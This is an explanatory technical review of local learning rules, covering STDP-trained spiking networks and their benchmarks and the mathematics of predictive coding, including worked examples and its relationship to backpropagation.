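| Mondal and Kumar | CIFAR-10 | 4 transformer blocks | None | Backpropagation | 94.35% |

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own preprocessing, architecture and tuning. Caviglia and colleagues released the NeuroTrain benchmark with their survey in May 2026 to run learning rules for spiking networks on the same small architectures. Each experiment makes 20 passes through the data, with ten trials to find good settings. The team present the accuracies as a snapshot rather than a ranking, since some rules need specialised architectures or more tuning to do their best.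 They keep the full results in an online repository that they expect to change. They conclude from the published literature, not from their benchmark, that STDP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains well below that of networks trained with surrogate gradients, the smoothed version of backpropagation for spiking networks.

### Four STDP layers and an R-STDP readout

The CIFAR-10 figure of 62.5% comes from the network that Attar and colleagues described in September 2026. A fixed front end first prepares each image without using labels. It removes correlations between neighbouring pixels, using statistics from patches of the training images, and separates positive from negative contrast. It then rescales each response by its range across the training set, before latency coding.

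In practice, the network is shallower than its four convolutional layers suggest. The first layer has 128 maps and filters of 5 × 5 pixels. The other three have 256 maps each, but their filters cover only one position, so they mostly recombine features found at the same place. Layers three and four also start out close to copying their input, and on the still-image datasets they learn at a rate of 0.003, compared with 0.1 in the first two layers.

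The fixed pathways around the deeper layers carry all the first layer's spikes to the readout, along with two small selections from later layers. The first selection contains the earliest spikes from layer two. The second keeps a spike only where layers two and four both spike for the same feature at the same position and at almost the same time. For Fashion-MNIST, about 1,180 spikes per image reach the readout, with at most 128 from the first selection and 16 from the second. The first layer therefore supplies at least 88% of these spikes.

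The network predicts the class whose readout neuron spikes first. This version of R-STDP gives each output neuron it updates its own graded error, much as the delta rule does, rather than using a single reward for the whole network. It compares each class's spike time with the average over all the classes that fired. It then strengthens a neuron of the correct class in proportion to how late it fires, and applies reversed STDP to wrong classes that fire too early.

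The network averaged 96.6% on MNIST, 86.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 62.5% on CIFAR-10 over several runs. It also scored 95.1% on N-MNIST, a version of MNIST in which the digits arrive as streams of brightness changes. The standard deviations were between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Only the readout was restarted between runs, so they don't include variation from retraining the earlier layers with STDP.

Accuracy fell the most when Attar and colleagues removed the front end and converted raw pixel brightness directly into spike times. It dropped to 9.80% on MNIST, 10.00% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.8% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level or slightly below. A network that answered "zero" every time would also score 9.80% on MNIST, since 980 of the 10,000 test digits are zeros. The raw pixels contain the necessary information, since even a linear classifier does well on them. The later stages had probably stopped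 responding usefully to this input.

Smaller changes to the front end reduce accuracy much less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.48% without the step that balances positive and negative contrast, and 58.12% with a simpler way of rescaling the responses. On Fashion-MNIST, removing either of two contrast steps changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The later STDP layers contributed far less than the first. Adding their spikes to the first layer's made little or no difference on MNIST and improved accuracy on the other three datasets. It corrected more errors than it introduced, but most images that the readout had misclassified using the first layer alone kept the same wrong label. Accuracy fell when the later layers' spikes replaced the first layer's.

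### The baseline behind the reported gains

Attar and colleagues report accuracy 18.2 points higher on Fashion-MNIST and 29.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 than a network that Mozafari and co-workers published in 2019 for recognising digits. The older network used STDP in its early layers and R-STDP in its deeper ones. It scored 68.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 33.3% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it did just as well as the newer network, scoring 97.0% against 96.7%.

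Both of those scores are lower than those of a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer. A linear classifier gets 83.5% on Fashion-MNIST in the tests of Ravichandran and colleagues and 41.1% on CIFAR-10 in those of Illing and colleagues. Measured against these figures, the new network's gain on CIFAR-10 is still substantial at 21.4 points, but most of its gain on Fashion-MNIST disappears, leaving 2.8 points.

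Attar and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining spikes from several depths. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two networks also differ in their front ends and readouts, and their own tests indicate that the front end matters more than the later layers. They also report a 73-point gain on N-MNIST, but they preprocessed the event streams only for their own network, and they label that result a diagnostic.

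### Learned features against random ones

If a network's accuracy comes mostly from its readout, the network should classify nearly as well with untrained features. Illing and colleagues tested this with networks that had one hidden layer and a readout trained by the delta rule. They fixed the hidden weights at random values in some networks and used random Gabor filters in others. Gabor filters are striped patterns that resemble the receptive fields of many V1 neurons, and here they varied in orientation and size.

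They compared these with three methods that learn features without labels: principal component analysis; independent component analysis, which extracts statistically independent features; and sparse coding, which describes each image with as few active units as possible. Local rules can implement all three. They used backpropagation through both layers as the upper reference. Every hidden layer had 5,000 units, each receiving input from a patch of 10 × 10 pixels.

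| Hidden layer | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| Fixed random weights | 98.4% | 52.0% |
| Fixed random Gabor filters | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Principal components | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| Independent components | 98.8% | 53.9% |
| Sparse coding | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 58.3% |

None of the label-free methods beat the fixed Gabor filters on either dataset, and only independent component analysis beat random weights. When every hidden unit received the whole image, learned features did better than random weights as long as there were fewer hidden units than pixels, but in very large layers random weights beat even sparse coding. Limiting each unit to a small patch of the image improved every label-free and random method by a wide margin, so the wiring of the hidden layer mattered more than whether its weights were learned.

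The spiking versions, in which STDP trained only the readout, scored 98.2% on MNIST with random weights and 98.6% with Gabor filters. Kheradpisheh and colleagues got 98.4% with features that STDP had learned, so a score of about 98% on MNIST is not evidence that STDP has learned useful features.

This control is limited because Illing and colleagues did not test features learned by STDP, which might be better than the ones they did test. Gabor filters also aren't a neutral starting point, because they build in knowledge of what images contain. Kheradpisheh and colleagues found that STDP features beat random crops, which are features copied from random patches of images, and this is some evidence in STDP's favour. However, random crops are a different control from random weights, and the two teams used different networks and readouts.

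A more powerful readout makes it harder to tell how much STDP contributes to accuracy. Ferré and colleagues, for example, passed their STDP features to a multi-layer perceptron, a conventional network whose hidden layers can learn further features from the labels, so the resulting accuracy can't be credited to STDP alone.

Attar and colleagues did not test their network with its four feature layers left at their random starting weights, so it is unknown how much STDP contributes to its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, those layers have about 183,000 weights, while the readout, which learns from labels, has about 988,000. The network's 62.5% accuracy is 6.9 points above the result for fixed Gabor filters, but STDP may not account for all of that difference, because the network's readout also receives 24,704 features instead of 5,000 and its front end does more to prepare the image.

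### Why more layers have not helped

Caviglia and colleagues conclude from the literature that STDP-trained networks work well only up to roughly five layers. A shortage of training images probably isn't the main reason. Attar and colleagues measured an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 56.4% with 10,000 training images, 61.2% with 30,000 and 62.5% with the full training set, so the gains from adding images were already shrinking.

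The lack of a task signal is a more likely cause, because STDP strengthens whatever is common and early, whether or not it helps to separate the classes. Yet with one hidden layer, learning without labels reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Ravichandran and colleagues trained a single large hidden layer with a Hebbian rule that does not use spike timing, and also let the network change which inputs its units received. With a linear readout, it scored 61.2% on CIFAR-10, better than the 58.3% that Illing and colleagues obtained with backpropagation through one hidden layer.

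Here too, the input and the wiring account for much of the result. The accuracy of Ravichandran and colleagues' network fell to 53.7% when its contrast filter used greyscale instead of colour. With the colour filter but fixed random connections, it was 53.3%.

The lack of a task signal hurts STDP's accuracy in deeper networks, since backpropagation can make good use of additional layers and STDP so far has not. A task signal also has to be accurate to help. Feedback alignment and target propagation both use labels, but Ravichandran and colleagues list their CIFAR-10 accuracies as 62.6% and 60.5%, about the same as their own label-free network. The best biologically motivated rule in their comparison, which also learns from labels, reached 79.9%.

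Early layers may also discard information that later layers need. Attar and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they replaced the first layer's spikes with those of later layers and improved when they kept both, which supports this explanation. The test is limited, though, because their later layers can barely combine features from different positions, so they were unlikely to build the larger patterns that make depth useful in other networks.

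A third possibility is that too few spikes reach the deeper layers. Falez found that firing rates drop drastically from layer to layer, which prevents researchers from stacking many layers. To counter this, the thesis proposes adaptive thresholds, a different way of coding the input as spikes, and a modified STDP rule. Caviglia and colleagues also report that residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output, were critical for learning beyond two or three layers.

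Residual connections preserve both information and activity, so their success does not distinguish between the two explanations. In another test, Attar and colleagues retrained the readout using only the earliest spikes it received. Accuracy fell gradually as spikes were removed. The network kept most of its accuracy with a small fraction of its spikes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but needed more on CIFAR-10. The readout can therefore work with fewer spikes if they are the right ones, which suggests that the larger problem is what the layers select. However, the test applied only to the readout, and a hidden layer that receives too few spikes may never reach its threshold and so never learn.

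### How other local rules scale

Other local rules help show which of these limits are specific to STDP and which result from locality. SoftHebb, a Hebbian method that Journé and colleagues published in 2022, learns its features without labels, as STDP does, but does not depend on spike timing. Ravichandran and colleagues report that it performs well with several layers and scales to STL-10 and ImageNet. If so, neither locality nor the lack of labels is enough to explain why STDP networks stop improving at about five layers. However, scaling to ImageNet does not mean that SoftHebb matches backpropagation's accuracy there.

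Layer-wise losses supply the task signal that STDP lacks. In DECOLLE, one of the methods in Caviglia and colleagues' survey, each layer has a readout with fixed random weights. An early layer can do well on its own readout and still produce features of little use to the next layer. Later methods train the readouts too. In some versions, each layer also uses its own earlier activity, which often narrows the gap to end-to-end training.

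Contrastive methods also avoid the backward pass. The forward-forward algorithm trains each layer to respond differently to correctly and wrongly labelled data, using one forward pass for each. Researchers have adapted it to spiking networks, and a related rule makes similar comparisons through local changes at each synapse. Traces Propagation, a 2026 method, sends information about the target forward through the network alongside the image. Caviglia and colleagues describe it as one of the few fully local rules scaled to deep convolutional networks.

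Their survey cites no ImageNet result for STDP itself. The ImageNet results it describes for spiking networks depend on gradients. Some come from conversion, in which researchers train an ordinary network with backpropagation and transfer its weights to a spiking one. An early converted residual network needed up to about 2,500 time steps to classify an image. Mondal and Kumar leave ImageNet to future work, even though they train their transformer with backpropagation.

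## How does predictive coding train a network?

Unlike STDP, predictive coding gives the early layers of a network information about the label, which it carries in the activity of the hidden units. During training, the network holds its output at the correct label and adjusts its hidden activities until they fit both the image and the label as closely as the current weights allow. It changes the weights only after this adjustment.

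### Two directions of prediction

*Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels, 2025) traces predictive coding back to work on signal compression in the 1950s. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned it into a model of the visual cortex in 1999. In their model, the units in each layer represent possible causes of the activity in the layer below. One unit might represent an edge and predict a row of dark pixels. Predictions travel down towards the image, and whatever they missed travels back up as errors.

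This is a generative model, meaning it describes how causes produce an image. It trains without labels. The network holds its lowest layer at the pixel values, adjusts the activities of all the other layers to reduce the prediction errors, and then changes the weights to reduce them further. After training on natural images, Rao and Ballard's network had receptive fields that resembled those of V1 neurons.

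Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, reversed the direction of prediction to make a classifier. In this discriminative form, the image enters at the first layer and the label at the last, and each layer predicts the next one.

| | Generative form | Discriminative form |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of predictions | From the highest layer to the image | From the image to the label |
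| Direction of errors | From the image to the highest layer | From the label to the image |
| Fixed during training | The image, and sometimes a label at the top | The image and the label |
| How to classify a new image | Adjust the activities with the image fixed, then read off the label | One forward pass |

The image is therefore at opposite ends of the two networks. Whittington and Bogacz suggested that their classifier corresponds to a different part of the brain from the visual model. When a child learns the sounds of letters, the correct answer is a sound, which arrives in the auditory cortex. The classifier models the path from higher, associative areas to the auditory cortex, and its input is a representation of the letter that visual areas have already processed. High accuracy in a discriminative network is therefore not direct evidence for Rao and Ballard's account of vision.

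In another network, the input and the answer each have their own branch, and the branches meet at the top. In a simple test with pairs of noisy numbers, this network predicted either number from the other. With equal noise settings for the two branches, it was only slightly less accurate in each direction than the best method for that direction.

### The energy

Both forms minimise the same quantity, the energy:

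E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(Wₖ, hₖ₋₁)‖²

Here hₖ is the list of activities in layer k, Wₖ is the matrix of weights leading into that layer, and fₖ(Wₖ, hₖ₋₁) is the prediction of hₖ from layer k − 1. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences over all units in the layer. The layers are numbered from 0 to L in the direction of the predictions. The image is h_L in the generative form and h₀ in the discriminative form, where h_L is the label.

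If each activity varies around its prediction according to a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the activities with the lowest energy are also the most probable ones. The negative logarithm of each activity's probability is then half the squared error plus a constant, and adding these up over all units gives the energy plus a constant.

Predictive coding can divide each error by a variance so that errors in unreliable units count for less, which standard backpropagation does not do. Casnici and colleagues point out that learning these variances can make the rule non-local, because a unit would need the variances of units it has no connection to. If a variance approaches zero, the error divided by it can also grow without limit. Most networks avoid both problems by fixing every variance at 1.

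### The two updates and what they need

A common choice for the prediction is Wₖφ(hₖ₋₁), where φ is the non-linear function of the units. The prediction error in layer k is then

εₖ = hₖ − Wₖφ(hₖ₋₁)

and the energy is half the sum of all the squared errors.

The activity hₖ affects the energy in two places. It appears directly in its own layer's error, εₖ, and it also determines the prediction of the next layer and hence εₖ₊₁. Differentiating the energy with respect to hₖ therefore gives two terms, and a step against the gradient changes the activity by

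Δhₖ = γ · [−εₖ + φ′(hₖ) ⊙ Wₖ₊₁ᵀεₖ₊₁]

where γ is a step size, φ′ is the slope of φ, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The term −εₖ pulls each unit towards the value that the previous layer predicts for it. The other term pulls it towards a value that would improve its own prediction of the next layer.

A weight matrix affects only one error, so its update has a single term:

ΔWₖ = η · εₖφ(hₖ₋₁)ᵀ

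For a single connection, the update is the error of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit. If the prediction is instead φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁), with the non-linear function applied last, the update is also multiplied by the slope of φ at the receiving unit.

| Quantity | What its calculation uses |
|---|---|
| Error in layer k | Activities in layer k, and the prediction from layer k − 1 |
| Change in an activity in layer k | The unit's own error and slope, and the errors in layer k + 1 weighted by the connections leading there |
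| Change in a weight into layer k | The error at the receiving end, and the activity at the sending end |

To make these calculations local, the network needs value units, which hold the activities h, and error units, which hold the errors ε. Each error unit receives excitation from its partner value unit and inhibition from the layer that makes the prediction, so its activity is the difference between these two inputs. The weight update is then Hebbian because it multiplies the activities of the two connected units.

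The transposed matrix Wₖ₊₁ᵀ in the activity update brings back the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz answer that the connections carrying predictions and those carrying errors can stay equal without transport if they start equal, because the learning rule changes both by the same product of activities. Preliminary simulations also suggested that the network could learn without exact symmetry.

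Whittington and Bogacz found the pairing of units harder to defend, since there is no evidence of one-to-one connections between value and error neurons in the cortex. In a later review, they describe a related model that needs no separate error neurons because it computes each error in a branch of the neuron itself, the apical dendrite. However, that model needs one-to-one connections elsewhere to train its inhibitory neurons.

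### The training algorithm

Training a discriminative network on one image takes four steps:

1. Set h₀ to the image and compute each layer from the one before it, as in an ordinary network. Every activity now equals its prediction, so all the errors are zero.
2. Clamp the output by replacing h_L with the correct label. The only errors that are not zero are now those at the output.
3. Run the inference phase, which repeats the activity update for all hidden layers while the weights stay fixed.
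4. Update every weight once, using the activities and errors at the end of the inference phase.

In practice, the network processes a batch of images together and averages their weight updates.

At the start of the inference phase, only the last hidden layer changes. This moves it away from its predicted value, and the resulting error changes the layer before it at the next step. Information about the label therefore moves back one layer per step. All layers can update at the same time, but a deep network needs at least as many steps as it has hidden layers before the label can affect its first weights.

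Some researchers clamp the output only softly, pulling it towards the target while the errors pull it back, as *Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks* (2023) describes. A generative network without labels has no input at the top from which to run a forward pass, so the algorithm in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) starts its activities at small random values. The inference phase can run for a fixed number of steps or until the activities almost stop changing, in which case images that the network already predicts well take fewer steps.

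Whittington and Bogacz used 20 steps per batch to save time, although the activities had not always settled by then. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 600 units had a validation error of 1.7 to 1.8%, the same as with backpropagation. MNIST is an easy dataset, so this result mainly confirms that the algorithm works.

Predictive coding alternates between updating activities and updating weights. This follows expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that estimates hidden causes and then improves the model that uses them. Expectation-maximisation would find the best weights for the current causes, but predictive coding takes only a small step towards them. Casnici and colleagues explain that this prevents a rare or noisy image from changing the weights much.

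### A worked example

The smallest useful case is a linear chain with one hidden unit. The input is 1, both weights are 1 and the target is 2. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 1.

Clamping the output at 2 leaves only the hidden activity h₁ free to change. The energy is

E = ½(h₁ − 1)² + ½(2 − h₁)²

where the first bracket is the hidden unit's error and the second is the output's error. At h₁ = 1 the errors are 0 and 1, and the energy is 0.5. Setting the derivative (h₁ − 1) − (2 − h₁) to zero gives h₁ = 1.5. Both errors are then 0.5 and the energy is 0.25. The inference phase has divided the original error of 1 equally between the two connections.

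The weight updates follow directly:

Δw₁ = η · 0.5 · 1 = 0.5η

Δw₂ = η · 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75η

Backpropagation would change both weights by η. With η = 0.1, predictive coding raises the weights to 1.05 and 1.075, and the next forward pass outputs about 1.13, up from 1.

With γ = 0.25, the hidden activity goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.4375, halving its distance from 1.5 each time. With γ = 0.5 it would reach 1.5 in one step, and with γ above 1 each step would take it further away. A real network has many units that affect one another, so no single step size suits all of them, and finding one that works is part of why these networks are hard to train.

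Changing the sign of the second weight shows how the rule assigns credit. If w₂ is −1, the forward pass outputs −1, and the first weight should now decrease. The energy becomes ½(h₁ − 1)² + ½(2 + h₁)², which is lowest at h₁ = −0.5. The hidden unit's error is −1.5, so w₁ changes by −1.5η. A two-factor Hebbian rule acting on the forward activities would change w₁ the same way whatever the sign of w₂. In predictive coding, feedback moves the hidden unit in the right direction before the weights change.

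The second weight changes by 1.5 × (−0.5) × η, or −0.75η, and becomes more negative. This would make the output worse if the hidden activity were still 1, but it improves the prediction from the new activity of −0.5. Predictive coding fits each weight to the activities found during inference, which can differ greatly from those of the forward pass when the error is large.

### Why testing takes one forward pass

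At test time, the network receives the image but not the label, so the output is free to change along with the hidden layers. A forward pass sets every activity equal to its prediction, which brings the energy to zero, its minimum, so an inference phase could not lower it.

The network would settle at the same activities if it started from different ones. A free output unit stops changing only when its error is zero. The layer before it then receives no error from the output, so it can settle only when its own error is also zero, and the same holds for each earlier layer. The settled activities therefore equal those of an ordinary network with the same weights.

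This argument depends on the direction of the predictions. In a generative network with the label at the top, a forward pass produces an image. To classify an image, the network must run an inference phase with the image fixed and the label free. Innocenti notes that the same procedure can complete a partly masked image, since a predictive coding network can fix any subset of its units and infer the rest.

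Because the discriminative form is identical to an ordinary network at test time, researchers can switch training methods partway through. In *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, Cardoni and Leroux (2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation and then retrained them on the same images turned upside down. Their smallest convolutional network reached 87.7% accuracy after retraining with predictive coding and 87.2% after retraining with backpropagation. Training from scratch on the upside-down images with backpropagation gave 88.2%.

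A brain or chip built from value and error units would still need time to produce its answer. In a predictive coding network, a signal passes through an error neuron between one layer and the next. Whittington and Bogacz calculate that it therefore crosses 2L − 1 synapses in a network of L layers, compared with L − 1 in models without separate error neurons.

The errors are zero at test time, when no label is present, and every weight update includes an error as a factor. The weights therefore stay the same without a signal to turn learning off. The network still needs to detect when the inference phase has finished. A single connection can detect only whether the two units it joins have stopped changing, and Whittington and Bogacz left open whether that would be enough.

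### Updating the weights during inference

*A Stable, Fast, and Fully Automatic Learning Algorithm for Predictive Coding Networks* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes incremental predictive coding, which keeps both update formulas but updates the weights after every activity step instead of once at the end of inference. This removes the need to know when inference has finished.

When both weights in the chain start at 1, with γ = 0.25 and η = 0.1, the first activity step raises the hidden activity to 1.25, which makes the errors 0.25 and 0.75. The weights change immediately, to 1.025 and about 1.094. The next activity step uses the new values, so the activities settle towards a point that moves as the weights change. If the chain kept the same example for long enough, the weights would fit it completely and the energy would fall to zero.

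The method needs no signal to separate inference from learning, although it still needs a way to determine when to move on to the next batch. Salvatori and colleagues derive it from incremental expectation-maximisation, which has been proven to converge when the updates run over the whole dataset at once, but their classification experiments used batches.

| Network and dataset | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | Incremental predictive coding |
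|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Three convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 with altered copies of the training images | 83.1% | 72.0% | 80.1% |

The incremental method helped most on AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, where it closed most of the accuracy gap between standard predictive coding and backpropagation. It was also much less sensitive to its settings. Of 96 combinations of settings tried on AlexNet, 88 came within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy, compared with 26 for standard predictive coding. All the accuracies in the table are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each method's settings by test accuracy.

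In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the incremental method's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 77.5% as the layers grew to seven times their original width, then fell to 76.1% at twenty times. Backpropagation was less accurate at every width, but its accuracy kept rising, from 67.9% to 75.5%.

### Errors in spiking networks

The errors in predictive coding can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing solutions by where they represent the error.

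Some networks have dedicated error neurons. These could show the sign of the error by firing above or below a baseline rate, but maintaining the baseline would require many spikes. Each error could also be represented by two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, like the ON and OFF cells of the retina. In the spiking neural coding network, each value neuron instead leaves a decaying trace of its recent spikes, and the error is the difference between this trace and the network's prediction of it. The weight update multiplies that error by the sending neuron's spikes. In another network, PC-SNN, each neuron fires at most once per image, and the error is the difference between its predicted and actual spike times.

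Other networks have no error neurons and represent the error in the membrane potential. A neuron's potential reflects the difference between the input and an estimate decoded from the network's own spikes, and the neuron fires only if its spike would improve that estimate. Neurons that contribute similar information inhibit one another, so they do not all correct the same error. Most models of this type that N'dri and colleagues list have fixed weights and explain efficient coding rather than learn to classify images. Another group of models has no explicit error signal and relies on competition between excitatory and inhibitory synapses.

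STDP could in principle carry out the weight update, but not with the curve that Bi and Poo measured. With that curve, the direction of the weight change depends on whether the receiving neuron's firing rate is rising or falling, but predictive coding requires it to depend on whether the rate is above or below a baseline. Whittington and Bogacz point to a different form of STDP that does this. It strengthens a connection whenever the two neurons spike close together, in either order, and weakens it slightly with every presynaptic spike.

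## Is predictive coding a form of backpropagation?

Predictive coding and backpropagation usually change the weights of the same network by different amounts, but several restrictions on predictive coding make the changes match. Researchers disagree about whether a match is desirable. Early researchers treated it as evidence that the brain could approximate backpropagation. Later, some of the same researchers, along with others, argued that the differences help predictive coding learn.

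### Comparing the updates

In the linear chain from the previous section, the input and both weights are 1, the output is 1 and the target is 2. Backpropagation multiplies the output error by the factors along the chain:

Δw₁ = η · (2 − 1) · w₂ · x = η

Δw₂ = η · (2 − 1) · h₁ = η

Predictive coding changes w₁ by 0.5η and w₂ by 0.75η. Backpropagation changes both weights equally, so using a different learning rate can't make the two methods' updates match.

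The difference arises because the inference phase halves the error used in both updates and raises the hidden activity used to update w₂.

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, start from a formula for the energy of a linear network whose activities have settled. For this chain it is

E = ½(2 − w₂w₁)² / (1 + w₂²)

Backpropagation reduces only the squared error in the numerator, whereas predictive coding reduces the whole fraction. Raising w₂ lowers the energy by bringing the output closer to the target, which contributes 0.5 to the update, and by increasing the denominator, which contributes the other 0.25. The loss and the energy are both zero when the output equals the target, so the two algorithms have the same perfect solutions but change the weights differently on the way to them.

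### When the two agree

Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding approximates backpropagation when the prediction errors are close to zero. If the target in the chain is 1.1 instead of 2, predictive coding changes the weights by 0.05η and 0.0525η, and backpropagation changes both by 0.1η. The two predictive coding updates are now nearly equal, so doubling the learning rate for predictive coding would almost remove the difference between the methods. In a network with several outputs, however, the denominator becomes a matrix, which can change the error's direction even when the error is small.

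A related condition avoids this problem. Song (2021) explains in *Predictive Coding Inspires Effective Alternatives to Backpropagation* that Whittington and Bogacz could also give the output layer a much larger variance than the hidden layers, so that the target barely changes the hidden activities. With an output variance of 100 and the original target of 2, the chain's updates are 0.99η and 1.00η once multiplied by 100 to restore their size. This is equivalent to nudging the output weakly.

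Predictive coding also gives the same weight updates as backpropagation if the predictions are held fixed. Ordinarily, a change in a hidden activity also changes its prediction of the next layer. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley instead froze every prediction at its value from the forward pass. In the chain, the output error then stays at 1 throughout inference. The hidden activity rises to h₁ = 2, where its own error is also 1 and balances the output error. If the weight updates use the original activity of 1, both equal η.

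If a deeper network's predictions are held fixed, each layer's errors settle at exactly the error terms that backpropagation would compute. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) proves this for any computation made of differentiable steps, including those that branch. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) calls the assumption of fixed predictions relatively restrictive because it stops the settling of one layer from influencing the others.

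In 2020, Song, Lukasiewicz and co-workers matched backpropagation exactly by timing the weight updates. The network must start from a forward pass and use an activity step size γ of 1, and each weight must change when the error first reaches the layer it feeds. In the chain, w₂ changes immediately after clamping, when the output error is 1 and the hidden activity is still 1. One step later, the hidden activity has moved to 2, its error is 1, and w₁ changes by η. With γ = 0.5, w₁ would change by only 0.5η, and in a deeper network the updates would halve again with each layer further from the output.

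Song tested these requirements on MNIST, using networks with 32 units in each hidden layer. The final weights matched those from backpropagation only when all the requirements held. The distance between the two sets of final weights was 0.024 when the starting activities varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and 108 when the standard deviation was 1.

The timing doesn't need an external clock, because a unit can detect when its error becomes non-zero after several steps at exactly zero. In Song's simulations, a window of four steps always identified the right moment. This method is probably too fragile for a brain, because noise would keep the errors from ever being exactly zero. Salvatori and colleagues extended the exact result to convolutional and recurrent networks.

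### Rosenbaum's objection

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, argues that the exact versions of predictive coding are hard to distinguish from backpropagation. With fixed predictions and γ = 1, a network computes the exact gradients in as many steps as it has layers. Each hidden layer's error starts at zero, changes once to the value that backpropagation would compute, and then stays there. Removing the updates that change nothing leaves an ordinary backward pass. Rosenbaum calls the result "just backpropagation with extra steps" and questions whether it is any more biologically plausible than backpropagation.

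Fixed predictions also remove some of predictive coding's distinctive features. The variances of the hidden layers normally make errors in unreliable units count for less, but Rosenbaum proves that with fixed predictions they no longer affect the weight updates. Changing the variances changes the values at which the activities settle, but the variance-weighted errors still equal backpropagation's error terms. Rosenbaum's experiments also show that large prediction errors do not necessarily correspond to surprising features of the input, contrary to the usual interpretation of predictive coding.

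Predictive coding can be accurate without matching backpropagation's gradients, at least on easy images. In Rosenbaum's tests with a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST, unmodified predictive coding was about as accurate as backpropagation even though its updates differed from the true gradients. With more than 100 small activity steps, the updates came close to the gradients in the last two layers but not in the first two.

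When a six-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 with standard predictive coding, its loss grew during training, while the version with fixed predictions performed about as well as backpropagation. The growing loss may be due more to the settings than to the method, since Salvatori and colleagues later trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with standard predictive coding.

### Settling before learning

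In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues argue that researchers were wrong to suppress the movement of hidden activities. In the process they call prospective configuration, the activities first move towards the pattern that the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activities change as a result.

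An example of why this order might matter needs a network with more than one output, because a single output can only rise or fall. Song and colleagues use the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but does not hear the water. It should then expect the sound less and the smell as much as before.

Their network has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with all weights starting at 1. It predicts 1 for both sound and smell, but the target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation reduces both the weight from the hidden unit to the sound output and the weight into the hidden unit. Both outputs depend on the hidden unit, so the prediction for smell also falls.

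In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles at 2/3. This reduces the error for the sound from −1 to −2/3 and creates an error of +1/3 for the smell. The network therefore strengthens the connection to the smell output, which compensates for most of the weakening of the shared connection. With the learning rate of 0.2 that Song and colleagues used, one update gives these predictions:

| | Sound | Smell |
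|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation corrects the sound more, but a higher learning rate would increase predictive coding's correction too. A better comparison is the size of the side effect relative to the correction. The smell falls 56% as much as the sound with backpropagation and 17% as much with predictive coding.

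Song and colleagues call this side effect interference. They measure it with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change needed in the outputs and the actual change. A value of 1 means the outputs moved straight towards the target. In this example, target alignment is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding.

### Tests of interference and learning speed

Song and colleagues tested whether the advantage extends beyond this example by measuring target alignment in random linear networks with 64 units per layer and up to 25 layers. After one update, alignment fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under predictive coding. They then trained networks of up to 15 layers on Fashion-MNIST, with only 60 training images per class. Test error fell faster with predictive coding than with backpropagation, and the difference grew with depth.

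The team's other classification tests resemble conditions that animals face. Most used Fashion-MNIST and a four-layer network with 32 units per hidden layer. They tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | One image per weight update | Predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower minimum error |
| Continual learning | Two tasks of five classes each, alternating every four updates for 84 updates | Predictive coding forgot less of the other task and relearned better |
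| Changing labels | Shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs every 64 passes through the data | Predictive coding had a particularly large advantage in average error |
| Limited data | Varied the number of training images per class | Predictive coding reached a lower minimum error with fewer images |

The continual-learning test was demanding because both tasks used the same five output units. The online test also showed that backpropagation depended more on batch size, because averaging over many images smooths out its erratic updates.

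These results do not show that predictive coding classifies better in general. Song and colleagues chose small networks, which had a test error of about 12% under ordinary training. They note that much larger networks exceed 95% accuracy with either algorithm, which leaves little room for a difference. They also chose learning rates by test error, which favours neither algorithm but makes the results of both look better.

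Predictive coding also did better than backpropagation in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but this is weaker evidence for prospective configuration. To save time, the team updated the weights at each of 16 inference steps instead of waiting for the activities to settle. They also gave backpropagation 16 updates per batch, which is not how people normally train with it.

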